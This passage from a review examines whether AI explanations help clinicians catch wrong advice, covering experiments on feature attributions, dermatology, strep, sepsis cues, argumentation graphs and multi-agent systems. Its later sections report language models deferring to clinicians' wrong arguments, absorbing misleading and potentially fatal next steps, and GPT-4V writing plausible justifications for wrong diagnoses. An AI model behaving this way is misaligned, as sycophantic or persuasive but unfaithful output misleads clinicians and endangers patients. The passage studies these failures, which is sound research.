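This is stronger evidence against Amann and colleagues' argument than the antidepressant study, because the errors were the kind their argument concerns. The explanations probably failed partly because a bias is a pattern across patients, and a clinician who reads only a handful of cases is unlikely to see it. Jabbour is more hopeful, and says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that there is "still a lot to be done" to develop better explanation tools.

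Other doctors may have read the explanations quickly or not at all. In the prescribing experiment, feature attribution barely changed the effect of the AI's advice. Doctors took an average of 79 seconds per case with the advice alone and 83 seconds when they also saw the attribution chart, a difference that was not significant.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive care physicians looked in a simulated ward, similar to the one where Festor and colleagues tested safe and unsafe doses. The screen showed four explanations with each recommendation: similar cases from the training data, the difference in estimated value between treatments, a mortality estimate and a feature attribution.

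If physicians used explanations to check suspicious advice, we would expect them to look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. They looked more at the screen as a whole, with an average of 962 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) against 704 for safe advice, but nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. With only 19 physicians, that difference could be due to chance. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who found a particular explanation more useful did not look at it more.

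### Language-model explanations of skin disease

A language model can write an explanation that is much easier to read than a chart. A study in *Nature Medicine* tested whether such text helps people notice mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* dates the study to 4 August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments.

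In the first, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. In the second, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which might show eczema, Lyme disease, a lymphoma of the skin or one of many other conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

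The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. All four showed the AI's prediction and its confidence, and three added either a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's output, and the other half saw the output first.

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

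| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Explanations would produce this pattern if they simply made people follow the AI more often. The written explanation had the best overall results because the AI was right five times out of six.

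With a less accurate AI, the order would change. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation gained an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost an extra 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, the text is worth adding only when

4.8 × p > 6.5 × (1 − p), which means p > 58%.

This assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate AI. An AI can easily be 83% accurate overall but less than 58% accurate for an unusual kind of patient, and those patients would be better off if the AI's advice came without explanations.

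The written explanations were unlikely to reveal the model's mistakes, because an image classifier made each prediction and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an abnormal but harmless mole for a melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a standard warning sign of melanoma that such moles can also show. A lay reader who checks the photograph will probably see the asymmetry and feel that she has verified the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features but often relied on ones that were ambiguous or only partly present.

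### Were the physicians resistant?

The AI helped the physicians differently. Without it, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. With it, their accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw the prediction alone and by 17.7 points when they also saw the written explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", which is true of the averages. But the difference was not statistically significant, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), so the experiment doesn't show that adding the explanation made physicians less accurate.

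Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the explanation against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

The difference may instead reflect the physicians' low starting accuracy. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so in nearly nine cases out of ten a wrong prediction could at worst replace one wrong diagnosis with another, leaving their accuracy score unchanged. Lay people started at about 70%, so wrong predictions could turn many more of their right answers into wrong ones.

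Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difficulty of the task by also giving it to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that expertise matters, since both groups saw the same photographs.

The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was. This measure works poorly for the physicians because it can count someone who ignores the AI as deferential. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of getting any case right. If the AI is wrong on two cases, she will miss both 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and be counted as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI would miss both only about 9% of the time. For the same reason, the definition partly explains why deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

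### Does it matter who goes first?

This affects how to read the study's finding on order. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the rise was not significant after adjustment for other differences. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who had the written explanation. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in clinicians' resistance to bad advice. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is a difference of three or four people, and the measure used to count them is already inaccurate.

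Final accuracy was about the same whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice. Those who answered first could still see the advice when they gave their final answer, while those who saw the advice first answered after it had disappeared. If the second group still followed the AI more, they must have remembered its advice.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This precaution is sensible and easy to take when there is time, but these results support it only weakly. It also has a drawback when the AI is good. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues answered first and rarely corrected their mistakes afterwards.

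Written explanations may also have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With the written explanation, the correlation was 0.49, and it held up even when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made it worse. If this holds in a larger sample, it matters for borderline cases, because a doctor who is less confident when she is wrong can better tell when to ask a colleague, even if her first diagnosis is no better than before.

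### Two experiments in which explanations seemed to help

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose strep throat from a short case description and a photograph of the throat. Each clinician first assessed four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist of signs such as fever and swollen glands. They then assessed four others using an AI prediction and one of three displays.

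The first display gave the AI's overall accuracy figures. The second showed feature attributions for redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue. The third showed four photographs of earlier patients, two that resembled the current case and had the same diagnosis, and two with the opposite diagnosis.

Participants found about 60% of the strep cases with each AI display and only 10% with the Centor score. This comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the score gave patients who had strep only an 11% to 17% chance of having it, so a clinician who relied on the score would have concluded that they didn't.

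Participants' accuracy varied more between displays for the patients without strep. They correctly identified 90% of these patients as not having strep with the example photographs, 77% with the accuracy figures and 65% with the feature attribution. Only the difference between the examples and the attribution was significant.

The examples may have helped because participants could see for themselves whether a throat looked more like the infected ones or the healthy ones, whereas a bar for "redness" has to be taken on trust. The photographs with the opposite diagnosis may have mattered most, but this is a guess because Gomez and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of example separately. In the skin study, similar images always had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so they could only support it, and they made lay people slightly more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

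A bigger problem is that the AI in the strep experiment was always right, so agreeing with it always counted as a right answer. Participants agreed with it in 76% of cases with the examples and 63% with the feature attribution, but we can't tell whether the examples were better evidence or just more persuasive. No participant saw the prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the explanations was better than none.

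The second positive result comes from a 2026 study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists with the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer.

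Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it did so, compared with 15 when it gave a short answer and 13 when it ranked five diagnoses. One woman had a melanoma of the eye that had spread through her body. GPT-4 identified it when reasoning step by step, but didn't include melanoma in its list of five diagnoses.

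One extra right answer in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if every radiologist accepted it and none would have found it alone. That assumption is extreme, so some of the benefit may well come from the reasoning. But when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the short answer was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. To settle this, they would need to give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the reasons.

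### Feeling informed and deciding better

Clinicians often say they want explanations, and often feel better for having them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations. Greater confidence is useful if it rises mainly when clinicians are right, but a general rise also makes them more confident in wrong diagnoses.

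Explanations may hardly change clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanatory heatmap. Only the prediction made a significant difference. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

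Rahman and colleagues asked 14 Australian clinicians what they would want from an alert that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians valued explanations for complex or unfamiliar patients and wanted the explanations to be short and optional. But they cared more about the alert's accuracy, and conflicting explanations did not bother them much. One senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and go to find out what was wrong with the patient.

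That attitude is reasonable for an alert, which only prompts her to examine someone. She will learn more from the examination than from any chart. The same tolerance would be riskier with a recommendation to start a drug, where the explanation might be her only basis for judging the advice. The interviews could not explore this because the prediction was correct in every scenario. Also, none of the clinicians had used AI-based decision support, so they were imagining how they would behave.

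They also expected explanations to be most useful to junior staff, who are still learning and may want to see the reasoning. The skin study suggests a difficulty with this, because medical students relied on the AI more than experienced physicians did but were less able to see what was wrong with it. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for a less experienced user, the explanation may become "part of the evidence that convinces them".

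### Evidence, persuasion or an unread chart

An explanation works as evidence only if the clinician tends to find it less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and that she finds its explanation convincing in 90% of those cases and in 85% of the cases where it is wrong. When she reads a convincing explanation, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 81%.

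The clinician has learned almost nothing from the explanation, though she may feel much more confident. Suppose instead that only 30% of the wrong recommendations come with a convincing explanation. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the recommendation is right to 92%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 36%, which is a good reason to override the recommendation.

To tell good advice from bad, a clinician needs something to check that doesn't depend on the AI's answer. If an explanation cites a potassium result, she can look it up, and if it shows infected and healthy throats, she can compare them with her patient's. It also helps if she knows what the finding should mean. A language model told to justify "melanoma" will find something suspicious about most moles, so its explanation will sound convincing whether or not the diagnosis is right.

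A reader who has not formed her own answer can judge an explanation only by how convincing its reasons sound, so the explanation works as persuasion. Physicians can be persuaded this way too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

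Clinicians tend not to read an explanation when they are already sure or in a hurry. Often this does no harm. The antibiotic prescribers rarely opened the explanations but still rejected most of the wrong advice. But when a mistake looks reasonable, its explanation will often look reasonable too. Before buying a system, a hospital could show its clinicians explanations for right and wrong recommendations, without saying which are which, and count how many of each they find convincing.

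## What should a system show a clinician who wants to probe its advice?

In interviews, clinicians say they ask for the reasons behind a recommendation mainly when it contradicts their own view or when they have no settled view.

### When clinicians ask for reasons

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. It displayed the risk that a patient's treatment would stop suppressing the virus, with a LIME chart of the features behind the estimate. One participant said they would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and they disagreed, but probably wouldn't if the rating matched their own impression. Wu and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, though they quote only that participant. The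 prototype was a mock-up with three invented patients and preset risk levels, so nobody was disagreeing with a real prediction.

Clinicians may respond differently to an AI when they are unsure than when they disagree with it. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who screen for or diagnose melanoma, 25 of whom had used or tested AI imaging tools. Experienced clinicians usually made their own decision and then checked the AI's answer for confirmation. In the few cases where they were still unsure, they consulted it as they would a colleague. But when one dermatologist imagined the AI calling a suspicious lesion benign, their response was to cut the lesion out. That makes sense when the cautious option is a minor procedure, and it requires no explanation from the AI. A doctor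 choosing between fluids and a vasopressor has no such cautious option, so she has more reason to ask questions when she disagrees with the AI.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* claims that clinicians probe hardest in "grey area" cases, but it bases this on interviews with only four people in obstetrics, one of them a medical student. None of them were among the 16 participants in its main experiment. Screen recordings from 12 of those participants measure probing more directly. Nine senior clinicians inspected individual points on a patient's risk curve an average of 2.1 times, and three junior ones 0.6 times. These figures compare senior with junior staff, so they don't show whether clinicians probe more in borderline cases than in clear ones.

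Some of this probing turned up faults. One chief physician noticed that the written summary listed a digestive disease as a factor when the patient's record had a zero for that item. Another doctor saw that the model gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone, which she did not usually watch, and said she would look into the literature. It is unclear whether probing improved decisions. In the only accuracy comparison, eight nephrology staff were right 72.5% of the time with the system and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose significantly among all 16 participants.

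A clinician who asks for the AI's reasons only when she disagrees with it won't examine them when both make the same mistake. For example, if both misdiagnose early heart failure as pneumonia, she won't open the explanation.

### Explanations on demand

In 2021, Jacobs, He and colleagues argued in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* that a system should show explanations only when a clinician wants them. Jacobs had also led the antidepressant experiment in which none of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. For the 2021 paper, the group worked with primary care clinicians to design a tool for choosing antidepressants. Ten clinicians took part in the first study and eight in the second, including four who took part in both.

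The first prototype predicted how likely a patient was to drop out of treatment and showed a chart of the features behind the prediction. The clinicians did not find the chart very useful. One said the features "just feel a little random". Primary care appointments in the United States average about 20 minutes, and the clinicians did not want to use part of each one to decide whether to trust the software. They preferred to decide once, based on randomised trials or their colleagues' experience.

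The researchers replaced the chart with a link to information about how they had validated the model. They also let clinicians edit the patient's symptoms and watch the recommendations change. In the second study, participants became curious again when the output surprised them, such as when the tool predicted a high risk of dropout for an apparently healthy middle-aged woman. It also rated nortriptyline, a drug few of them would try early, as a good option. One clinician said this would make them stop and consider whether the patient had bad migraines, which the drug can also treat. But most participants abandoned advice that conflicted with what they knew.

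Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose explanations that appear on request and show how the recommendation departs from standard guidelines. Such explanations are contrastive, meaning that they give the reasons for recommending this drug rather than the usual one. One might read: "Guidelines suggest an SSRI first. This patient has already tried one without success, and her record lists migraine." A doctor can check both facts in seconds, but with a chart of 20 features, the doctor would have to guess which ones led to the different recommendation.

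Nobody has tested the proposal. The software must represent the guideline and identify why its own advice differs, which is hard for a network that learned from outcomes and never used the guideline. Explanations on demand also help only clinicians who ask for them, and the antibiotic prescribers described earlier rarely did. Jacobs and colleagues accept that if clinicians have no time to review each prediction, developers must do more work beforehand to learn where the tool is likely to err and when it should show nothing.

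Clinicians also wanted to know how old the data were. The HIV prototype numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant asked when someone had recorded an entry about injecting drugs. An outdated input is one of the strongest grounds for rejecting a prediction, and a date beside each input would let clinicians spot outdated ones without understanding the model.

### Eight kinds of information

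*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, from Sivaraman's group, treats a display as a set of cues, each a separate piece of information that may affect how a clinician thinks about the patient. It does not assume that a system must give one recommendation and then explain it. The group built eight cues for sepsis treatment and recorded what physicians did with them.

All eight came from the same calculation. A neural network trained on intensive care records represents each patient's condition as a point in an abstract space, so that similar patients lie close together. For a new patient, the software finds the 100 nearest neighbours and summarises their features, treatments and outcomes.

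| Cue | What it showed | What it tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | How the patient resembled her neighbours | Nothing the researchers could observe |
| Unusual features | How she differed from them | Made physicians recheck their assessment |
| Risk score | Share of neighbours who died or later received a vasopressor | Confirmed a plan, or encouraged a small trial of treatment |
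| Risk by plan | Whether neighbours given one treatment did better than the rest | Settled a choice between two plans |
| Peer action | How often clinicians chose a treatment | Reassured physicians or raised second thoughts |
| Consensus | Whether over 60% of clinicians chose the same plan | Drew physicians towards that plan |
| Plan mention | The name of a possible treatment | Made physicians consider it |
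| Recommended plan | One treatment presented as best | Led them to accept, adapt or reject it |

The researchers first joined six care teams on morning rounds at four hospitals in one academic system. The clinicians they interviewed saw little use for AI in decisions that a protocol already settles, such as starting antibiotics at the first sign of sepsis, but more use in decisions that vary from doctor to doctor, such as how much fluid to give. Then 25 physicians in specialist training thought aloud through four difficult cases, three with an AI display and one without.

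One patient, a man in his seventies, had been in intensive care for two days. He was on several vasopressors and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine chose them. Of the six who had no AI, one considered them. With so few people, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds, showing physicians an option makes them more likely to consider it, whatever information comes with it.

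Physicians often treated a recommended plan as a starting point. The researchers call one such response **adaptation**. For a woman in her sixties, one display favoured adding a second vasopressor. A physician agreed that she might need it but decided to give fluid first and add the drug only if she did not respond. This resembles the negotiation in the group's 2023 study, but in this study the researchers coded each thought separately instead of assigning each person to a type.

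In a **justified rejection**, disagreeing with the AI helps the clinician reason about the case, even though the AI's plan may be poor. Another patient had low blood pressure, a failing liver and no urine output, and the AI's most favourable plan was to give her neither fluids nor vasopressors. While explaining an objection to this plan, one physician arrived at a possible diagnosis of hepatorenal syndrome, in which liver disease causes the kidneys to fail. That diagnosis called for a higher blood pressure, so the physician chose a vasopressor.

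The third response, **acknowledging equipoise**, means recognising that no option is clearly better. For the woman in her sixties, one display showed no significant difference in deaths between the vasopressor options. A physician took this to mean that "you could have done anything here" and felt free to follow their usual practice.

That inference is risky with 100 neighbours. Suppose ten of the 50 who received a drug died, compared with 15 of the 50 who did not receive it. The death rates are 20% and 30%, an enormous difference in intensive care, but a standard significance test would not detect it. The display would show no difference, and a physician would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the choice didn't matter.

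When a display does report a difference, the treatment may not have caused it. If 10% of treated neighbours and 30% of untreated ones died, the test would flag the difference, but doctors may have withheld the drug from the sickest patients. One participant compared the predicted outcomes for the man in his seventies and concluded that "giving diuretics is the way to go", but the neighbours' records could not establish that. A display could at least show how the treated and untreated neighbours differed before treatment, so that a clinician could judge whether the comparison was fair.

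Some participants wanted the software to leave out options no reasonable doctor would consider. Others got no result for the plan they cared about, because the software gave none when fewer than ten of the 100 neighbours had received the treatment. The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, and its participants were physicians in training, who may use such cues differently from senior physicians.

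### Ranked options, evidence and opposing arguments

Designers can combine the cues in many ways, and a useful test of any design is what it lets a clinician do when she is in doubt.

A ranked list of treatments with predicted outcomes shows the clinician how far her own plan falls below the top one. If predicted survival is 71% with the top treatment and 70% with hers, what she knows about the patient should easily outweigh the ranking. If it is 40% with hers, she should look again. But the list gives her no way to check whether the predictions are right. In the 2023 sepsis experiment, a ranked display also made cases feel harder.

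Tim Miller, who co-wrote *Designing for Contestation*, proposed a different approach called "evaluative AI" in 2023. The clinician chooses a hypothesis, and the system lists the evidence for and against it without recommending anything. Suppose she suspects a patient with low blood pressure needs more fluid. The system might list the rise in his pressure after the last litre as evidence for this, and his heart failure and increasing oxygen needs as evidence against it. She can then test the opposite hypothesis the same way. This approach suits a clinician who already has a view, but it helps less if she hasn't thought of the right diagnosis, because she won't ask for the evidence on it.

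Cabitza and colleagues address that gap with what they call "judicial" protocols. An "oracular" system gives one answer, while a judicial one presents opposing arguments and lets the clinician decide between them. She sees the case against her own view without having to request it. The danger is false balance, because a language model can write equally fluent cases for a diagnosis with a 95% probability and one with a 5% probability. A doctor who reads the two side by side may think the question is open. The system would need to show probabilities beside the arguments, or evidence that she can check.

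### Arguments that change the conclusion

In all the designs so far, finding a flaw in a reason does not change the output. If a clinician rejects one bar of a SHAP chart, for example, the model's prediction stays the same. Computational argumentation differs because the software calculates its conclusion from the arguments themselves. Each argument can attack others, and in the simplest version an argument stands unless a standing argument attacks it.

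Suppose a woman with sepsis and pneumonia still has low blood pressure after two litres of fluid. The system holds four arguments:

- **Vasopressor:** start the drug now, because her blood pressure is low.
- **Fluid:** give another litre first, so the drug can wait. This attacks Vasopressor.
- **Overload:** she needs more oxygen, which suggests that fluid is collecting in her lungs. This attacks Fluid.
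- **Pneumonia:** the infection in her lungs explains the extra oxygen. This attacks Overload.

Nothing attacks Pneumonia, so the system accepts it and rejects Overload, which Pneumonia attacks. With Overload rejected, the system accepts Fluid, rejects Vasopressor, and recommends fluid. The doctor doubts the pneumonia argument, so she scans the lungs and finds fluid in both. She enters this finding as a fifth argument, **Scan**, which attacks Pneumonia. The system now rejects Pneumonia, accepts Overload, rejects Fluid, and recommends the vasopressor.

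Real evidence is rarely all or nothing, so many systems give each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. When an argument has one attacker, a common rule is

strength = starting score × (1 − strength of the attacker).

| Argument | Starting score | Strength before the scan | Strength after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0.9 | – | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Overload | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
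| Fluid | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Vasopressor | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The doctor can also use the scores to see how clear the scan has to be. If she gave it a score of 0.3, perhaps because it was blurred, Fluid and Vasopressor would tie at about 0.38. Any clearer scan would favour the vasopressor. She therefore knows what the decision depends on and whether repeating the scan is worth the time, which is close to what a clinician needs in a borderline case.

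This kind of challenge can succeed, as Moreira and colleagues require of a contestable system. But the starting scores are judgements, and a clinician may know no better than the developer whether Overload deserves 0.8 or 0.6. Probing the graph won't reveal missing arguments either. If the patient also has heart failure and it isn't in the graph, every step may still look sound. And if the graph was added only to explain the predictions of a separate neural network, the clinician can defeat every argument without changing the prediction.

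### Agents that disagree in view

*CHORAL* produces opposing interpretations by dividing the work among several AI agents. The system uses phone and activity data and the person's own reports to estimate how their mental health will change over the next two weeks. One agent assembles a timeline. Four others read it separately for signs of depression, anxiety, stress and poor sleep, and a coordinating agent combines their assessments. The four then review the combined version and can object, for example that it understates a concern about anxiety. The review can last up to three rounds, and the clinician can read the objections.

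Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians, 14 of them still in training, each reviewed four cases, two with CHORAL and two with a single agent that wrote all its assessments in one go. They rated both on a seven-point scale.

| How well the system helped clinicians to | Single agent | CHORAL | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| See alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| Find grounds for a challenge | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
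| Tell what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Trace the supporting evidence | 5.20 | 5.55 | No |
| Prioritise concerns for follow-up | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |

The interviews suggest that disagreements between CHORAL's agents helped clinicians find which claim to check. An agent's objection pointed to a particular claim, and some participants went back to the patient's data to see which reading had better support. Clinicians who doubted the single agent's conclusion had to work out for themselves which part of the reasoning was at fault. Few participants wanted to read the agents' whole exchange during an appointment. One asked to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved", which would be a sensible default for any system of this kind.

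These are ratings of helpfulness, and nobody checked the clinicians' judgements against what later happened to the patients. In a separate test without clinicians, on data from 74 college students, CHORAL scored about the same as assuming that each student's state would not change. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to high-risk and low-risk states, was 67.3%, compared with 67.2% for that assumption and 63.9% for the single agent. CHORAL did catch 118 of 295 deteriorations, which the no-change assumption can never predict. But only 29% of its warnings were correct, so a clinician using it would have many wrong warnings to challenge.

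The comparison also cannot show that visible disagreement caused the higher ratings, because CHORAL could look up more of the patient's history than the single agent could, and its screens showed more of the intermediate reasoning.

Agreement among the agents should reassure a clinician very little, because they all run on the same underlying language model, with different instructions. If four reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing an error, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time if they were independent, but could miss it 30% of the time if they shared a blind spot. The researchers warn against treating the agents' agreement as independent confirmation, but one participant felt a little more comfortable knowing that the answer had been "checked from several angles". Disagreement among the agents can still usefully direct a clinician's attention.

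### Should the system recommend anything?

Some researchers would leave the recommendation out. If the software only organises the evidence, the clinician must do the reasoning herself and keeps more control over the decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment on nutrition in which people who saw AI explanations without recommendations learned more than people without AI. Those who received a recommendation after deciding for themselves did not. The participants were members of the public working online, and what they learned about food is weak evidence of how well doctors would treat patients. In another study the paper cites, some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a synthesis of the evidence to a risk score that might challenge their authority.

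The study's experiment tested the idea under time pressure. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six American health systems judged whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support, a synthesis of the patient's information, or both the synthesis and a recommendation. The researchers controlled the AI's output and made some recommendations wrong.

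Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the synthesis and recommendation than with no AI. The synthesis alone brought no significant improvement. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI support, so the experiment doesn't show whether the recommendation made the difference, but it gives no reason to withhold recommendations. Neither kind of support slowed people down. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many had already formed a view, so it often served as a check on their decision. It might have influenced them more if it had appeared at the start.

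Participants disagreed sharply about the recommendations. Some liked having something to check their decision against, while others thought the advice lacked nuance and might bias them. The version with a recommendation was still the most popular.

Clinicians in calmer settings also wanted to be told what to do next. One of the HIV clinicians, who could already judge risk from the patient's viral load, said, "I need something to intervene on." In the first antidepressant study, a doctor looking at the dropout score wondered what they would do differently if it were higher. The redesigned tool addressed this by suggesting steps such as an earlier follow-up visit, which participants welcomed. Without a suggested action, a risk score can leave clinicians with another number to interpret but no recommendation to accept or reject.

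A display that leaves out the recommendation isn't neutral either. Physicians in the reasoning-cues study considered diuretics after seeing them named, and several dropped a plan after learning that few of their peers had chosen it. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians could read the most common treatment as a recommendation. This influence is harder to contest than an open instruction because the clinician may not notice that the display favours one option. If a developer already knows which treatment the model ranks first, it may be more honest to state it, show the runner-up and the margin between them, and let the clinician open the evidence for both.

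## What happens when a clinician argues with a language model?

A clinician can object to a language model's recommendation in ordinary words, but she can't know beforehand how much her objection will change the recommendation. In an argumentation system, she can inspect the rule that determines how her objection changes it.

Dialogue is still useful because a clinician can ask why the model favours a diagnosis, give it a fact it lacks or dispute a step in its reasoning, and the model can then revise its answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model wrote that a patient had a fever. A physician replied that the case description did not include one. The patient's temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4 °F, and the model withdrew the claim.

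That physician was right, and anyone could check the temperature. But suppose a doctor insists that a patient has pneumonia when the model has correctly identified a clot in the lung. If the model changes its answer whenever she objects, it can't catch her mistakes, but if it never does, she can't correct its mistakes. Ideally, it would change its answer when she offers a new fact or a sound argument. Her disagreement alone should carry less weight, though it is still some evidence if she has examined the patient.

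### How the clinician's view gets into the answer

A clinician can influence a model without arguing with it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each configuration was a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. No clinicians took part. The researchers wrote the clinicians' input themselves, partly from the published discussion of each case.

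Each configuration analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's next steps. In the third, the list left out the correct diagnosis, and the next steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

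Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4. Expert input significantly improved results in all 21 configurations, and misleading input significantly worsened them in 14. With misleading input, GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall on its high reasoning setting.

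The gain of 20.4 points doesn't show that the models reasoned better, because a model that copied the expert's list would also include the correct diagnosis. The models did better when the clinician had already listed the correct diagnosis, so the pair would have found it anyway, and worse when she had missed it and most needed help finding it. Sharing her view could therefore raise the models' average score while she and the models together miss more diagnoses.

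Lopez and colleagues call this effect **content steering**, in which the model's answer includes diagnoses or recommendations from the clinician that it would not have produced alone. They distinguish it from **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is right. A clinician can see when a model agrees with her, but steering is harder to notice because her diagnosis appears in what looks like an independent analysis. After expert input, the share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of her next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

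The models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 with high reasoning 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11%. A doctor who proposes a dangerous step and then finds it in the AI's plan may take the plan as a second opinion supporting it.

### Corrigibility and resilience

To study open disagreement, Lopez and colleagues continued conversations in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list. They asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. If it chose wrongly, a simulated clinician argued for the correct one. If it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. This gives two measures:

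- **Corrigibility** is the share of cases in which a model that was wrong accepts the correct argument.
- **Resilience** is the share of cases in which a model that was right keeps its answer against the wrong argument.

A useful model needs both. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the clinician is right, c the model's corrigibility and r its resilience. If one of the two is right in every disagreement, the model's answer after the argument is correct in this share of cases:

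p × c + (1 − p) × r.

The last column of the table applies the formula to the results, assuming that the clinician is right half the time.

| Model | Wrong model accepts correct argument | Right model gives way to wrong argument | Correct after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 52% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% | 70% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | About 27% | About 6% | About 60% |
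| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 53% |

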